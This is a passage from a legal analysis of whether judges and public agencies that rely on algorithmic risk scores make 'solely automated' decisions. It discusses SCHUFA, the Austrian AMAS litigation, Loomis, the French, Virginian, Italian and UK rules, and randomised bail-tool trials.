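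Treating the score as the decision also helps the prisoner because prisons and probation services, unlike courts acting judicially, generally come under the supervision of a data protection authority. The prisoner could therefore complain about the score to a body with the power to investigate, but not about how the judge used it.

SCHUFA is less helpful to a prisoner challenging the order refusing release, because the Court did not decide what happens to a lender's refusal if the score behind it was unlawful. A prisoner who proved that the score breached the ban would still need national procedural law to exclude the score or reopen the refusal of release.

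### Does the reasoning carry over to courts?

The Court's formal answer, in paragraph 73, is narrow. It mentions a credit information agency, a person's ability to pay and a third party that establishes, implements or ends a contract. A government could fairly argue that none of this describes a prison service and a court. But the Court was answering the Wiesbaden court's question, which was about credit, and its reasons in paragraphs 44 to 46 do not depend on contracts or on SCHUFA being a private company. A national court could therefore use the distinction to decline to follow SCHUFA, but it would not be a very good reason.

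A stronger objection is that a court hears people and gives reasons. The lender refused OQ without a hearing, but a defendant can tell the judge that the score counts a conviction twice, and the judge can ask the probation service for an explanation. The gap in protection is smaller when the final decision-maker can obtain information and the person can respond to it.

How much smaller depends on what the judge can find out. Often the judge receives a number or a category, and perhaps a list of the factors. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the judge, like the lender, can't pass on an explanation they were never given. The defence can correct a wrong date of birth but can't argue that the model gives age too much weight. The judge's reasons are limited in the same way, because a judge who relied on the score can say that it was high but not why.

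The hearing and the reasons can show that the judge did not draw strongly on the score. A judgment that rests on the prisoner's recent violence and failed treatment, and mentions the score once, looks very different from a refusal by a bank that considered little besides the score. A score can therefore still be a decision despite these safeguards, but they may often prevent it from being one in a particular case.

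Applying the SCHUFA judgment to courts need not turn ordinary machine-produced evidence, such as a breath test or speed camera result, into a decision, even when a judge relies on it almost entirely. The Court based its finding in paragraph 47 on SCHUFA's activity being profiling. A speed camera measures what a car did and does not evaluate the driver's character or predict the driver's behaviour. Some forensic tools may be harder to classify, but a reoffending score is a standard example of profiling.

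Criminal cases are harder because the Law Enforcement Directive governs them, and the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR. The broad meaning of "decision" should probably apply to both laws, since they share the key phrase. However, only one of the Court's two practical reasons applies under the Directive. The risk that authorities split a decision into stages to avoid the restriction is just as strong. But a narrow reading would not deprive a defendant of the right to information about the logic involved, because the right of access in Article 14 of the Directive does not include it. Civil cases are simpler because the GDPR would apply to both bodies if, for example, a youth welfare office sent a family court a score for the risk of harm to a child.

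On balance, the broad concept of a decision applies fairly easily to courts, but a lawyer would have to establish strong reliance afresh for each kind of score and each kind of hearing.

### What "draws strongly" means

The Court did not define the phrase. The judges adopted it from the Wiesbaden court's question and pointed to the finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. They set no percentage and did not explain whether a score still counts if the final decision-maker relies heavily on it but other evidence would have led to the same result.

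The German text suggests an answer, because its test is more demanding than the English one. In German, the language of the case, the test in paragraph 73 is whether the contract "maßgeblich abhängt" (roughly, "depends decisively") on the score. A judge who relies heavily on a score but would have refused release anyway because of a recent assault has drawn strongly on the score in the ordinary English sense, but it is doubtful whether the refusal depended decisively on it.

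The German version also fits the Court's purpose better. The Court wanted to regulate scores that determine what happens to people, and a score that only confirms a conclusion the judge had already reached doesn't do that. But the German test requires a court to work out what the judge would have decided without the score, which neither the judge nor the prisoner can easily show.

### The Austrian employment service

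The closest public-sector test of SCHUFA is the dispute over the Austrian employment service's algorithm for jobseekers. An early ruling in the service's favour was overturned in light of SCHUFA, but the service eventually won.

The employment service, known as AMS, began developing the system in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. It was called AMAS, short for the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system". It used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The model took into account:

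- age group, gender and nationality group;
- education, occupation and previous career;
- health impairments and caring duties;
- the regional labour market and how long AMS had been dealing with the case.

AMAS then placed the jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS intended to give the most support to people in the medium group. A low estimate could therefore keep someone from getting an expensive training course. Counsellors were to use the result as the starting point for a conversation and then agree on a plan with the jobseeker. If the jobseeker saw their prospects differently, the counsellor had to record the disagreement.

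In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMS from using the system as of the planned starting date unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision. But it considered the guidelines non-binding and not open to outside review, and it could not rule out that some counsellors would rely on the profile alone.

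AMS challenged the ban before the Federal Administrative Court and won in December 2020. The authority had argued that counsellors might routinely adopt the computed value because AMS was shortening its consultations. The court replied that this concerned whether AMS would properly supervise the system, not whether the system was lawful. It decided the case on the official procedure and did not consider actual practice.

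The authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for SCHUFA before it ruled. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the Luxembourg judgment, the court overturned the ruling that had favoured AMS (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It held that AMAS could still be an automated decision even though counsellors had the final say. In SCHUFA, too, the lender had made the last decision. The test was whether the computed value largely determined which group a jobseeker was placed in.

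The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also considered the training and instructions meant to stop counsellors from accepting the result without question. These might show that the grouping did not rest exclusively on AMAS, but they did not rule out that AMAS was still the determining factor. This is the clearest judicial statement that review can be substantial enough to keep the final decision outside the restriction while the score remains subject to it.

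The ruling also extended SCHUFA to a case with only two parties. The CJEU had stressed that SCHUFA involved three, but AMS both calculated the value and used it. The Austrian judges wrote that a possibly "purely formal" separation between the processing and the decision it influenced did not help AMS. By that reasoning, a court that ran a risk tool itself could not avoid the question of whether the score was the decision just because no outside agency had sent it.

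The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found the employment service's statute clear enough to justify processing the data in general, including the health data, but the statute contained nothing that authorised an automated decision under Article 22(2)(b). A general power to assess jobseekers was therefore not enough if AMAS was the determining factor. A law that lets a probation service "assess the risk of reoffending" could be inadequate for the same reason.

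The judges did not decide whether AMAS was in fact the determining factor. The lower court had made no precise findings on how counsellors would use the result, which other factors they would consider or how much those factors would count. The judges therefore sent the case back and instructed the lower court to hold a hearing.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, concluding that its algorithm, AMAS, did not make prohibited automated decisions. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by the EU agency that studies working conditions, attributes the ruling to counsellors' full authority to make the decision and their ability to use additional information to override the algorithm's recommendation.

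The counsellor's final say should not have been enough, since the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had just held that it did not settle the matter. Information that AMAS lacked, such as motivation or debt, is more relevant because it could reduce the weight of the tool's estimate. VOL.AT says the dispute was about whether the tool would significantly influence counsellors' decisions, which is closer to the question the higher court had sent back. Even so, a counsellor who can override an estimate may still give it considerable weight.

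The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound notes that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one, but neither Eurofound nor VOL.AT reports that it did. The ruling makes little practical difference to AMS, which had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost development work worth about 2.5 million euros. The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving the system.

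A government could use the outcome to defend risk scores in court. A judge has at least as much authority as a job counsellor and usually hears more evidence that the tool did not consider. If those features were enough for AMS, they should be enough for a judge. The comparison is imperfect because AMAS never went into nationwide use, so the Austrian courts had to predict from the plans, guidelines and training how counsellors would behave. A court reviewing a risk score in daily use can look at what judges have done with it, so good guidelines should count for much less.

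### Proving reliance in a particular case

SCHUFA left national courts to decide what evidence of reliance to accept, and Austrian and German courts have taken different approaches. Most of the cases concern credit scores and the right to an explanation, but a defendant would face the same problem.

On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled that the mere possibility that a score largely determined a significant decision about someone gives that person no right to an explanation. A man had asked a credit agency to explain its assessment of him. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and the lower court found that such scores were generally a decisive factor in whether customers could pay by invoice or instalments. The higher court held that the lower court should also have established that someone took a specific decision about this man, that the score largely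 determined it and that it affected him significantly.

Munich's Higher Regional Court (OLG München) took a similar position in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), holding that a person cannot obtain an injunction against automated scoring without setting out a decision that rested largely on the score.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has since made it easier to prove that a score determined a decision. In October 2026 it ruled on claims against SCHUFA and, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant who had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent its customers over twelve months. In enquiries from the same bank, his stated probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43%,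 with no explanation. The Federal Court accepted that a refusal shortly after a score is transmitted can be enough to show that the score determined it.

Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts") that the rulings set a dangerous course, even though SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue.

A defendant could easily meet the Austrian requirement of a specific decision by pointing to the signed and dated detention order. Proving that the score determined the order would be much harder. The German approach, which relies on timing, would probably make this too easy to prove. In a criminal court the score nearly always arrives shortly before the order, but so do the police file and the prosecutor's application, so the timing does not show that the score was the cause. When a bank refuses a loan without giving reasons, timing may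 be the best evidence. A judge gives reasons, which are better evidence than timing, though not conclusive.

### Decisions taken in several steps

SCHUFA involved two steps, a score and a refusal, but criminal justice often involves more. For example, a tool calculates a score, a probation officer reads it and proposes a sentence, and the judge considers the proposal. The judge may pay little attention to the score but follow an officer who relied on it heavily.

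The score can still have a large influence when officers and judges each exercise a little discretion. Suppose officers proposed custody for 90% of offenders with a high score and the courts agreed with 89% of those proposals, the rate that Ugwudike cites for pre-sentence reports in England and Wales. About 80% of high scorers would then go to prison, even though the officer and the judge might each honestly report having considered other factors. It's unclear whether 80% would satisfy a test that the CJEU based on "almost all cases", and much of the agreement would reflect the seriousness of the crimes.

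It is better for a court to follow the score through the whole process and ask at each step what the next person could have changed and whether that person had any information beyond what the tool or the previous official supplied. If the court looks only at the last step, it may find that the judge genuinely reviewed the case and stop there. Looking only at the first step may lead it to treat every score in the file as a decision, even scores that nobody took seriously. The 2023 Austrian ruling supports the step-by-step approach, because it required findings on the other factors and their weight instead of relying on the counsellor's formal power.

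The Dutch SyRI case of 2020 involved a similar chain. SyRI combined records from several public bodies and reported people whose data suggested benefit fraud. A benefit office could withdraw a payment only after officials had investigated. The district court in The Hague found that the risk report had no legal effect of its own but significantly affected the person's private life. It struck down the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because the government had disclosed too little about the risk model for anyone to check it. The court did not decide the Article 22 question, so the judgment is not a precedent for SCHUFA. It does show that, nearly four years before SCHUFA, judges were willing to consider the effects of an intermediate score even though humans still had to investigate and decide.

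The CJEU may clarify the law further in the pending case C-568/25, *Universal Versand*. For now, a probation service that sends scores to judges cannot safely assume that Article 11 or Article 22 applies only to the court. If the score in practice determines judges' decisions, the service may need specific statutory authorisation to produce it.

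## Do laws written for courts draw the line in the same place?

The argument for complementary inputs depends on the word "solely". Lawmakers and courts setting rules specifically for judges have often chosen other words, which changes the result. France, Wisconsin, Virginia and Italy each have a rule for courts or criminal justice. The United Kingdom has a general rule that also applies to courts.

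Two judges each have a defendant whose risk score is "high". Judge A signs off on whatever outcome the score indicates. Judge B reads the whole file, finds the case evenly balanced and sends the defendant to prison because of the score.

| Law | Deciding words | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule on automated decisions | "Based solely on automated processing" | Unlawful unless a law authorises it | Lawful |
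| France | The score may not be a basis ("fondement") | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Wisconsin | The score may not be "determinative" | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Virginia | "Involvement of a human decision-maker" | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Italy | The decision is always reserved to the magistrate | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| United Kingdom | "No meaningful human involvement" | Lawful with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | Probably lawful, without those safeguards |

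"Lawful" here means only that the rule in that row does not prohibit the order. In the EU, the score Judge B used could still itself count as a solely automated decision under SCHUFA.

### France leaves out the word "sole"

Article 47 of the French Data Protection Act has separate rules for court decisions and other decisions. A court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not have as its basis ("pour fondement") automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Other decisions with legal or significant effects may not be made solely on the basis of ("sur le seul fondement") automated processing, with some exceptions. An Assemblée nationale (lower house of parliament) text on the reuse of court rulings sets out both rules under the provision's former number, Article 10.

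The drafters appear to have left out "sole" deliberately, since they used it in the next sentence. The original *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) already contained this difference.

Premise 1 of the common argument is therefore false in a French court, where the restriction also covers decisions based only partly on automated processing. A judge can review the score, hear the defendant, weigh ten other factors and still breach the rule if the score is one of the grounds for the order.

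A detention order needs a separate check because Article 47 belongs to the general part of the Act, while the main French rules on criminal data are in Articles 87 to 114 (FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, 2026, *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*). Parliament added a matching sentence to those rules, which is now Article 95. Forteza, the rapporteur for the data protection bill, drafted it in *Amendement N° CL104* (2018), and the committee adopted it. The Senate had wanted to prohibit court decisions based on profiling, but Forteza objected that this would protect people less than a ban on court decisions based on automated processing of personal data.

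The Law Enforcement Directive allows France to be stricter, since it lets member states provide stronger safeguards than its own.

The French ban covers only decisions that assess behaviour, so a ruling on the boundary between two gardens would normally fall outside it. The processing must also be intended to evaluate "personality". In Forteza's text, the sentence on other decisions is broader and mentions processing meant to "predict or evaluate" personal aspects. A government could argue that a tool based only on recorded facts, such as the Public Safety Assessment, predicts an event and does not evaluate personality. If that argument succeeded, the court's order would be an "other decision". The word "sole" would then apply, and the government could again argue that the score was only a complementary input.

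This argument is not strong. A court wants the score because it is supposed to show what sort of risk this person poses, and Forteza's explanation points to a broad ban. The argument would be even weaker for a tool like OASys that takes attitudes into account.

How far the argument applies in France depends mainly on what "fondement" means. The word could cover any ground that contributed to the decision, or only a ground the decision rests on. On the second reading, a judge could look at a score that merely confirmed a conclusion already reached from the file. Judge B would be in breach on either reading, because the score is the reason the defendant went to prison. A French judge may therefore be able to read a score, but can't safely use it to decide a close case, where it would be most useful.

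Officials have described the rule in different ways. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review from the French data protection authority's research lab, writes that Article 47 "excludes" judicial decisions based on automated processing, while other significant decisions generally require human intervention. This summary gets the contrast right but omits the limits concerning behaviour and personality. A document accompanying a written parliamentary question, also from the Assemblée nationale, describes Article 47 as the main guarantee against a wholly algorithmic justice. The text goes further than that, since a ban on decisions based solely on automated processing would already prevent wholly algorithmic judgments.

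The French rule bars judges from basing an order on a score, which gives them a good reason to leave the score out of the written judgment, whether or not it influenced the decision. The defendant then has less to appeal against than in a system where judges discuss scores openly. A score can also reach the judge inside an expert's report. If a psychiatrist uses a statistical scale and then gives a personal opinion on dangerousness, the prosecution will say that the court relied on the psychiatrist. This is the complementary-input argument applied to the expert's report instead of the judge's decision.

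### Wisconsin: the score may not decide the case

American courts have no equivalent of Article 22. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant instead challenged a risk score under the constitutional right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision is still one of the most detailed judicial statements on how a sentencing judge may use a score.

Prosecutors alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated his risk of pre-trial, general and violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten and classed him as high risk on all three. The report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether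 someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in determining the right sentence.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history on supervision) and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences came to six years of initial confinement and five of supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

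Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score described a group and not him, that it took his gender into account, and that he could not check its accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, kept the weights secret. At a hearing on this request, a defence expert testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions on imprisonment and that the court did not know which population it was comparing Loomis with. The judge replied that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS.

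The Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent. Loomis could not check how COMPAS turned his answers into a score, but the court did not think due process required that. It noted that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court also accepted that, because the scores were based on group data, a sentence might not be properly individual if the score were the determinative factor. It therefore allowed the score but limited its use.

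A Wisconsin judge may treat the score as one relevant factor in:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison;
- assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community;
- setting the conditions of probation or supervision.

The judge may not use the score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also explain the other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed".

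Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings that the tool's weights are secret, that it uses group data, that studies suggest it may rate minority offenders disproportionately high, and that it was intended for corrections staff, not sentencing judges. In 2016 the warnings also had to cover the lack of a completed validation study on Wisconsin's population. The court expected the warnings to change as research developed.

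### Independent support and "other factors"

Even read strictly, the Working Party's example requires only that the other factors could have changed the result. *Loomis* requires more, because those factors must be able to justify the sentence without the score.

Suppose a defendant has a short record, a steady job and a high score. The judge seriously considers probation but imposes a year in prison because of the score. Under the strict European reading, this is a human decision, because the judge took account of the job and would have granted probation if it had been a little more secure. In Wisconsin, the sentence is unlawful unless the offence and the record justify the year by themselves, however long the judge thought about it.

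The *Loomis* standard is closer to SCHUFA, where the CJEU also considered whether the score had a determining role. In Wisconsin, a determining role makes the sentence improper, whereas in the EU it makes the score itself a restricted decision, which a legislature can authorise if it provides safeguards.

A judge can also meet the requirement of independent support even when the score changed the sentence. A sentencing judge has a range to choose from, and a serious crime with a bad record can support many sentences within it. If the facts could justify either two years or four, and the score moved the judge from two to four, the judge can still truthfully write that the facts support four. To rule out any influence, the judge would have to make the stronger claim that they would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

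Loomis's judge did make the stronger claim, and the Supreme Court relied on it when it found that he had given the score "little or no weight". But he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and at the original hearing he had listed the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He may well have been right about his own thinking, but people are not very reliable at reporting what influenced them, and a judge defending a sentence has an interest in saying the score mattered little. A court is unlikely to find otherwise, because Wisconsin law requires a defendant who alleges that the judge relied on an improper factor to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

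Another problem with the word "independently" is that some of the same facts counted twice, once through the score and once directly. According to the developer's guide that the court cited, COMPAS relies largely on criminal history. The questions in Loomis's report included how often he had returned to custody while on parole and faced new charges while on probation. The judge then cited his history on supervision as a separate reason. The seriousness of the crime was more clearly separate, because a prediction of reoffending does not measure how much punishment someone deserves.

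The permitted and prohibited uses are also hard to separate. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but may not use it to determine whether the offender goes to prison. For many defendants these are the same question, since a person who can't be supervised safely goes to prison. The judgment is more permissive about scores that help a defendant, because it expressly approves using them to divert low-risk offenders from prison. The French rule applies equally to scores that help a defendant, so a French court may not base a release on a low score.

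Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to object that the majority sometimes used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. In her account, considering a score means observing it and weighing it with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. The distinction is reasonable but difficult to apply to a factor that a judge has weighed and found persuasive.

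Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would give an appeal court more to examine than a list of other factors. She also revealed how little the Supreme Court had understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

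Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, raised a more practical criticism in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. The judgment prohibits judges from treating a high score as determinative, but he argued that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence or an alternative to prison much less likely. If Slobogin is right, judges may be unable to follow the warnings, because they would have to read a score and then keep it from deciding the sentence.

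*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin courts, and it interprets the Constitution and state sentencing law, not a rule on personal data. A European court could still use the independent support that *Loomis* requires as evidence of whether the score determined the result. The score is less likely to have done so if the judgment's other reasons plainly justify the order, provided that those reasons don't just restate the tool's inputs.

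### Virginia drops "solely" and asks for less

The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025) to pass both houses used wording very like Europe's. It barred decisions about criminal offenders made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. According to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on such tools, which he described as often biased and lacking in transparency.

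The Governor then recommended changes. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a briefing for legislators, described them as "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker", but they also changed the substance of the rule. The version that the Virginia General Assembly enacted on 2 April 2025 no longer contains the word "solely" and bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

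The law now in force, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), applies to decisions on pre-trial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation, parole and several other matters. It defines an AI tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. An ordinary risk score calculated by a computer should therefore qualify, even if most people wouldn't call it artificial intelligence.

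Judge A, who signs whatever the score suggests, has arguably decided solely on the basis of a prediction, so the order would have been open to challenge under the first version. Under the amended version that was enacted, the prosecution can reply that a human decision-maker was involved, because a judge signed the order. The statute does not require the involvement to be meaningful, which is close to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's lenient reading of Article 22.

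The defence's one good answer is that the statute also requires the judicial officer, or whoever else is responsible, to make the decision. A lawyer could argue that a judge who adopts every score has not made the decision. That argument would be easier to win if the legislature had kept "solely" or added "meaningful".

The amendment also narrowed the provision on legal challenges. The first version mentioned objections to the use of a tool, a recommendation or a prediction. The enacted law mentions only recommendations and predictions, although the legislative briefing stated that the Governor's amendments removed the requirement altogether. A defendant can certainly object to the use of the score in his own case. It is less clear whether the provision helps him challenge the tool in general, for example because nobody has tested it on people in Virginia. The provision preserves only challenges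 already "permitted by law", so it creates no new right to see the weights or the data.

Judge B does not violate the Virginia statute. The common argument is stronger there than in the EU, because the statute does not even require the judge to consider other factors.

### Italy reserves tasks to the magistrate

By contrast, Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, a general statute on artificial intelligence, reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting orders when courts use AI. It leaves the Ministry of Justice to regulate the use of AI in organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling ancillary administration.

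The Italian rule therefore reserves certain tasks for the magistrate, while Article 22 concerns the basis of the finished decision. The difference matters when a score contributes to only one step. Suppose a judge interprets the law, chooses the order and writes the reasons, but takes the finding that the defendant is dangerous straight from the score. The order as a whole is probably not based solely on automated processing, but the defence can argue under Article 15 that the tool made a factual assessment reserved for the magistrate.

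An Italian judge may still read a score and find it convincing, as with an expert's opinion. Article 15 is more permissive than the French rule because it does not prohibit automated evaluation as a basis for a decision. Judge B assessed the evidence, including the score, and then adopted the order, which probably satisfies Article 15. Judge A did not really do either. The word "reserved" makes clear that the judge must decide, but it gives little help in proving whether the judge did. A court deciding whether a judge's signature is enough would face much the same problem as a court applying "solely".

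### The United Kingdom defines "solely" and relaxes the ban

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

That last requirement creates some difficulty for Judge B, because a risk score is profiling and in this case it was the deciding factor. But Judge B read the file and might have ordered release, and it would be odd to call that involvement meaningless. Judge B's order is probably outside the rule and Judge A's inside it. The extent of profiling would then matter most in cases between the two, such as that of a judge who reads the file but departs from the score only once in several hundred cases.

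Separate provisions for law enforcement use the same definition and would apply to sentencing. They cover only decisions with adverse effects, so they would not cover the automatic release of low-risk defendants. Whether Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers such releases is open to argument.

Whether a decision counts as solely automated matters less in the UK than in the EU. The Act no longer bans solely automated decisions in general, though it keeps a stricter rule for those that use sensitive data. Other solely automated decisions are allowed if the person is told about the decision and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A score based on age and criminal record would normally fall under these lighter rules. OASys might not, because some of its information on drink and drugs could count as health data.

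Judges have no general exemption from these provisions. British law exempts documents a court creates in criminal proceedings from several individual rights, including access and correction, but not from the rules on automated decisions. As in the EU, the data protection regulator can't supervise a court acting in its judicial capacity, so a defendant who suspects that a judge adopted a score without weighing it would have to appeal.

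The UK has adopted the stricter view of human involvement, but a defendant now gains less by proving that it was missing. A British defendant who shows that the judge only signed the order may be entitled to have a person reconsider it. In the EU, the same evidence would make the order unlawful unless a statute had authorised it.

### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have brought the GDPR a little closer to the British approach, at least in tone. It would have replaced people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule allowing such decisions only if one of the three existing exceptions applied. The contract exception would have applied even if a human could have made the same decision.

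The proposal kept the word "solely" and did not define it. A family judge who weighed a score against other evidence could therefore still have argued that the decision was not based solely on automated processing. The rewording might have settled in litigants' favour an old dispute about whether the rule is a ban or a right that someone has to invoke, since "only if" reads more like a ban.

The proposal would have changed even less for criminal courts, because it did not amend the Law Enforcement Directive. The two articles would still have shared their key phrase, but their structures would no longer have been similar, and lawyers would have had a new reason to doubt that guidance on one applies to the other.

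The rewrite may never become law, because the member states' governments removed it from their first draft and talks with the European Parliament have not begun.

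## Do judges take account of other factors once they have seen a score?

The argument's fourth premise is that judges do take account of other factors once they have seen a score. Researchers can't watch a judge weigh evidence, so they count how often judges depart from a tool's recommendation and compare decisions made with and without a score. Nearly all the field studies come from the United States, and most concern bail. American judges often depart from scores, in some places more often than they follow them, which supports the premise. But the departures vary greatly from judge to judge, and in some courts these departures make decisions less accurate or less equal.

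### Dane County: the same court with and without a score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who have been arrested soon appear before a judicial officer, who orders either a signature bond, which lets them leave without paying anything, or cash bail, which requires a deposit. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county ran a randomised trial with Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab. The officer and the lawyers received the Public Safety Assessment in half of the hearings.

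The tool rates the risks of missing court and of a new offence from 1 to 6 and flags an elevated risk of violence. A formula combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judicial officer may ignore the recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judicial officer also had a police affidavit about the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the arrested person's job, family and time in the area.

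Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The rates below are calculated from the 1,891 cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues tabulated in a 2024 preprint, where they call the officer a judge.

| | Judge had not seen the recommendation | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
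| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge ordered cash bail | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge ordered a signature bond | 56.7% | 48.4% |

Judges who had not seen the tool's recommendation still agreed with it in about 70% of cases, presumably because they and the tool both used the same criminal record. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Judges who knew that the tool recommended cash bail still ordered a signature bond in almost half of those cases, so they were not simply following its recommendations.

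The score mattered more for defendants with high ratings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports in its summary of the trial's final results that, among people rated 5 for new criminal activity, 58% got a signature bond when the officer had no score and 45% when the officer had one. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. The score therefore changed the decision for roughly one in eight of these defendants, although the officer had other evidence and was free to decide otherwise.

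A score can decide the outcome even when a judicial officer considers other factors. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond and the defence for a signature bond. The officer considered other factors, but they were evenly balanced. Calling it "a close call", the officer decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and ordered the signature bond, to the defendant's benefit.

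Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the tool made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who went on to offend or miss court. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, because someone given cash bail never shows how they would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the trial was randomised, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. If judges with the score give signature bonds to fewer of these people, they must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly more of them. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

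The study found no significant difference. Following the tool's recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more defendants would have been given unnecessary cash bail.

Griffin and colleagues also found no improvement in later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. They suspect that the tool distinguished poorly between high-risk and low-risk people in Dane County, and that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

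The trial covered one county, and other judges might respond differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to a score. According to the paper, such differences can skew a trial's results.

### Utah: judges with only the paperwork

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second randomised trial of the same tool, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there make the first bail decision online, without a hearing and without the defendant or any lawyer taking part. They read the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, nearly always from the arresting officer, and can also search for a criminal record.

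Without the tool, judges ordered cash bail when it would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. With the tool, the figure was 46.1%. Among only the cases where the tool's recommendation was release, judges ordered cash bail about 72% of the time when they saw the recommendation, compared with 80% when they did not. Overall agreement between judges and the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, much the same increase as in Dane County.

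Utah's judges had fewer other factors to consider than Dane County's but departed from the tool about twice as often. This was because they were stricter than the tool, ordering cash bail or detention in roughly three quarters of cases even when they had its output. A judge who demands bail from almost everyone will often disagree with a lenient tool without reading any file closely. Such orders are not based solely on the score, but they don't show that the judge considered the individual.

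### Virginia: a score at sentencing

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for non-violent felonies and sex offences. For non-violent felonies, a low score leads to a recommendation to divert the offender from prison or jail. For sex offences, a high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range. The judge makes the final decision in both cases.

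Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. People one point apart are otherwise much alike, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off probably comes from the recommendation. Non-violent offenders who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below, and their sentences were 34% longer.

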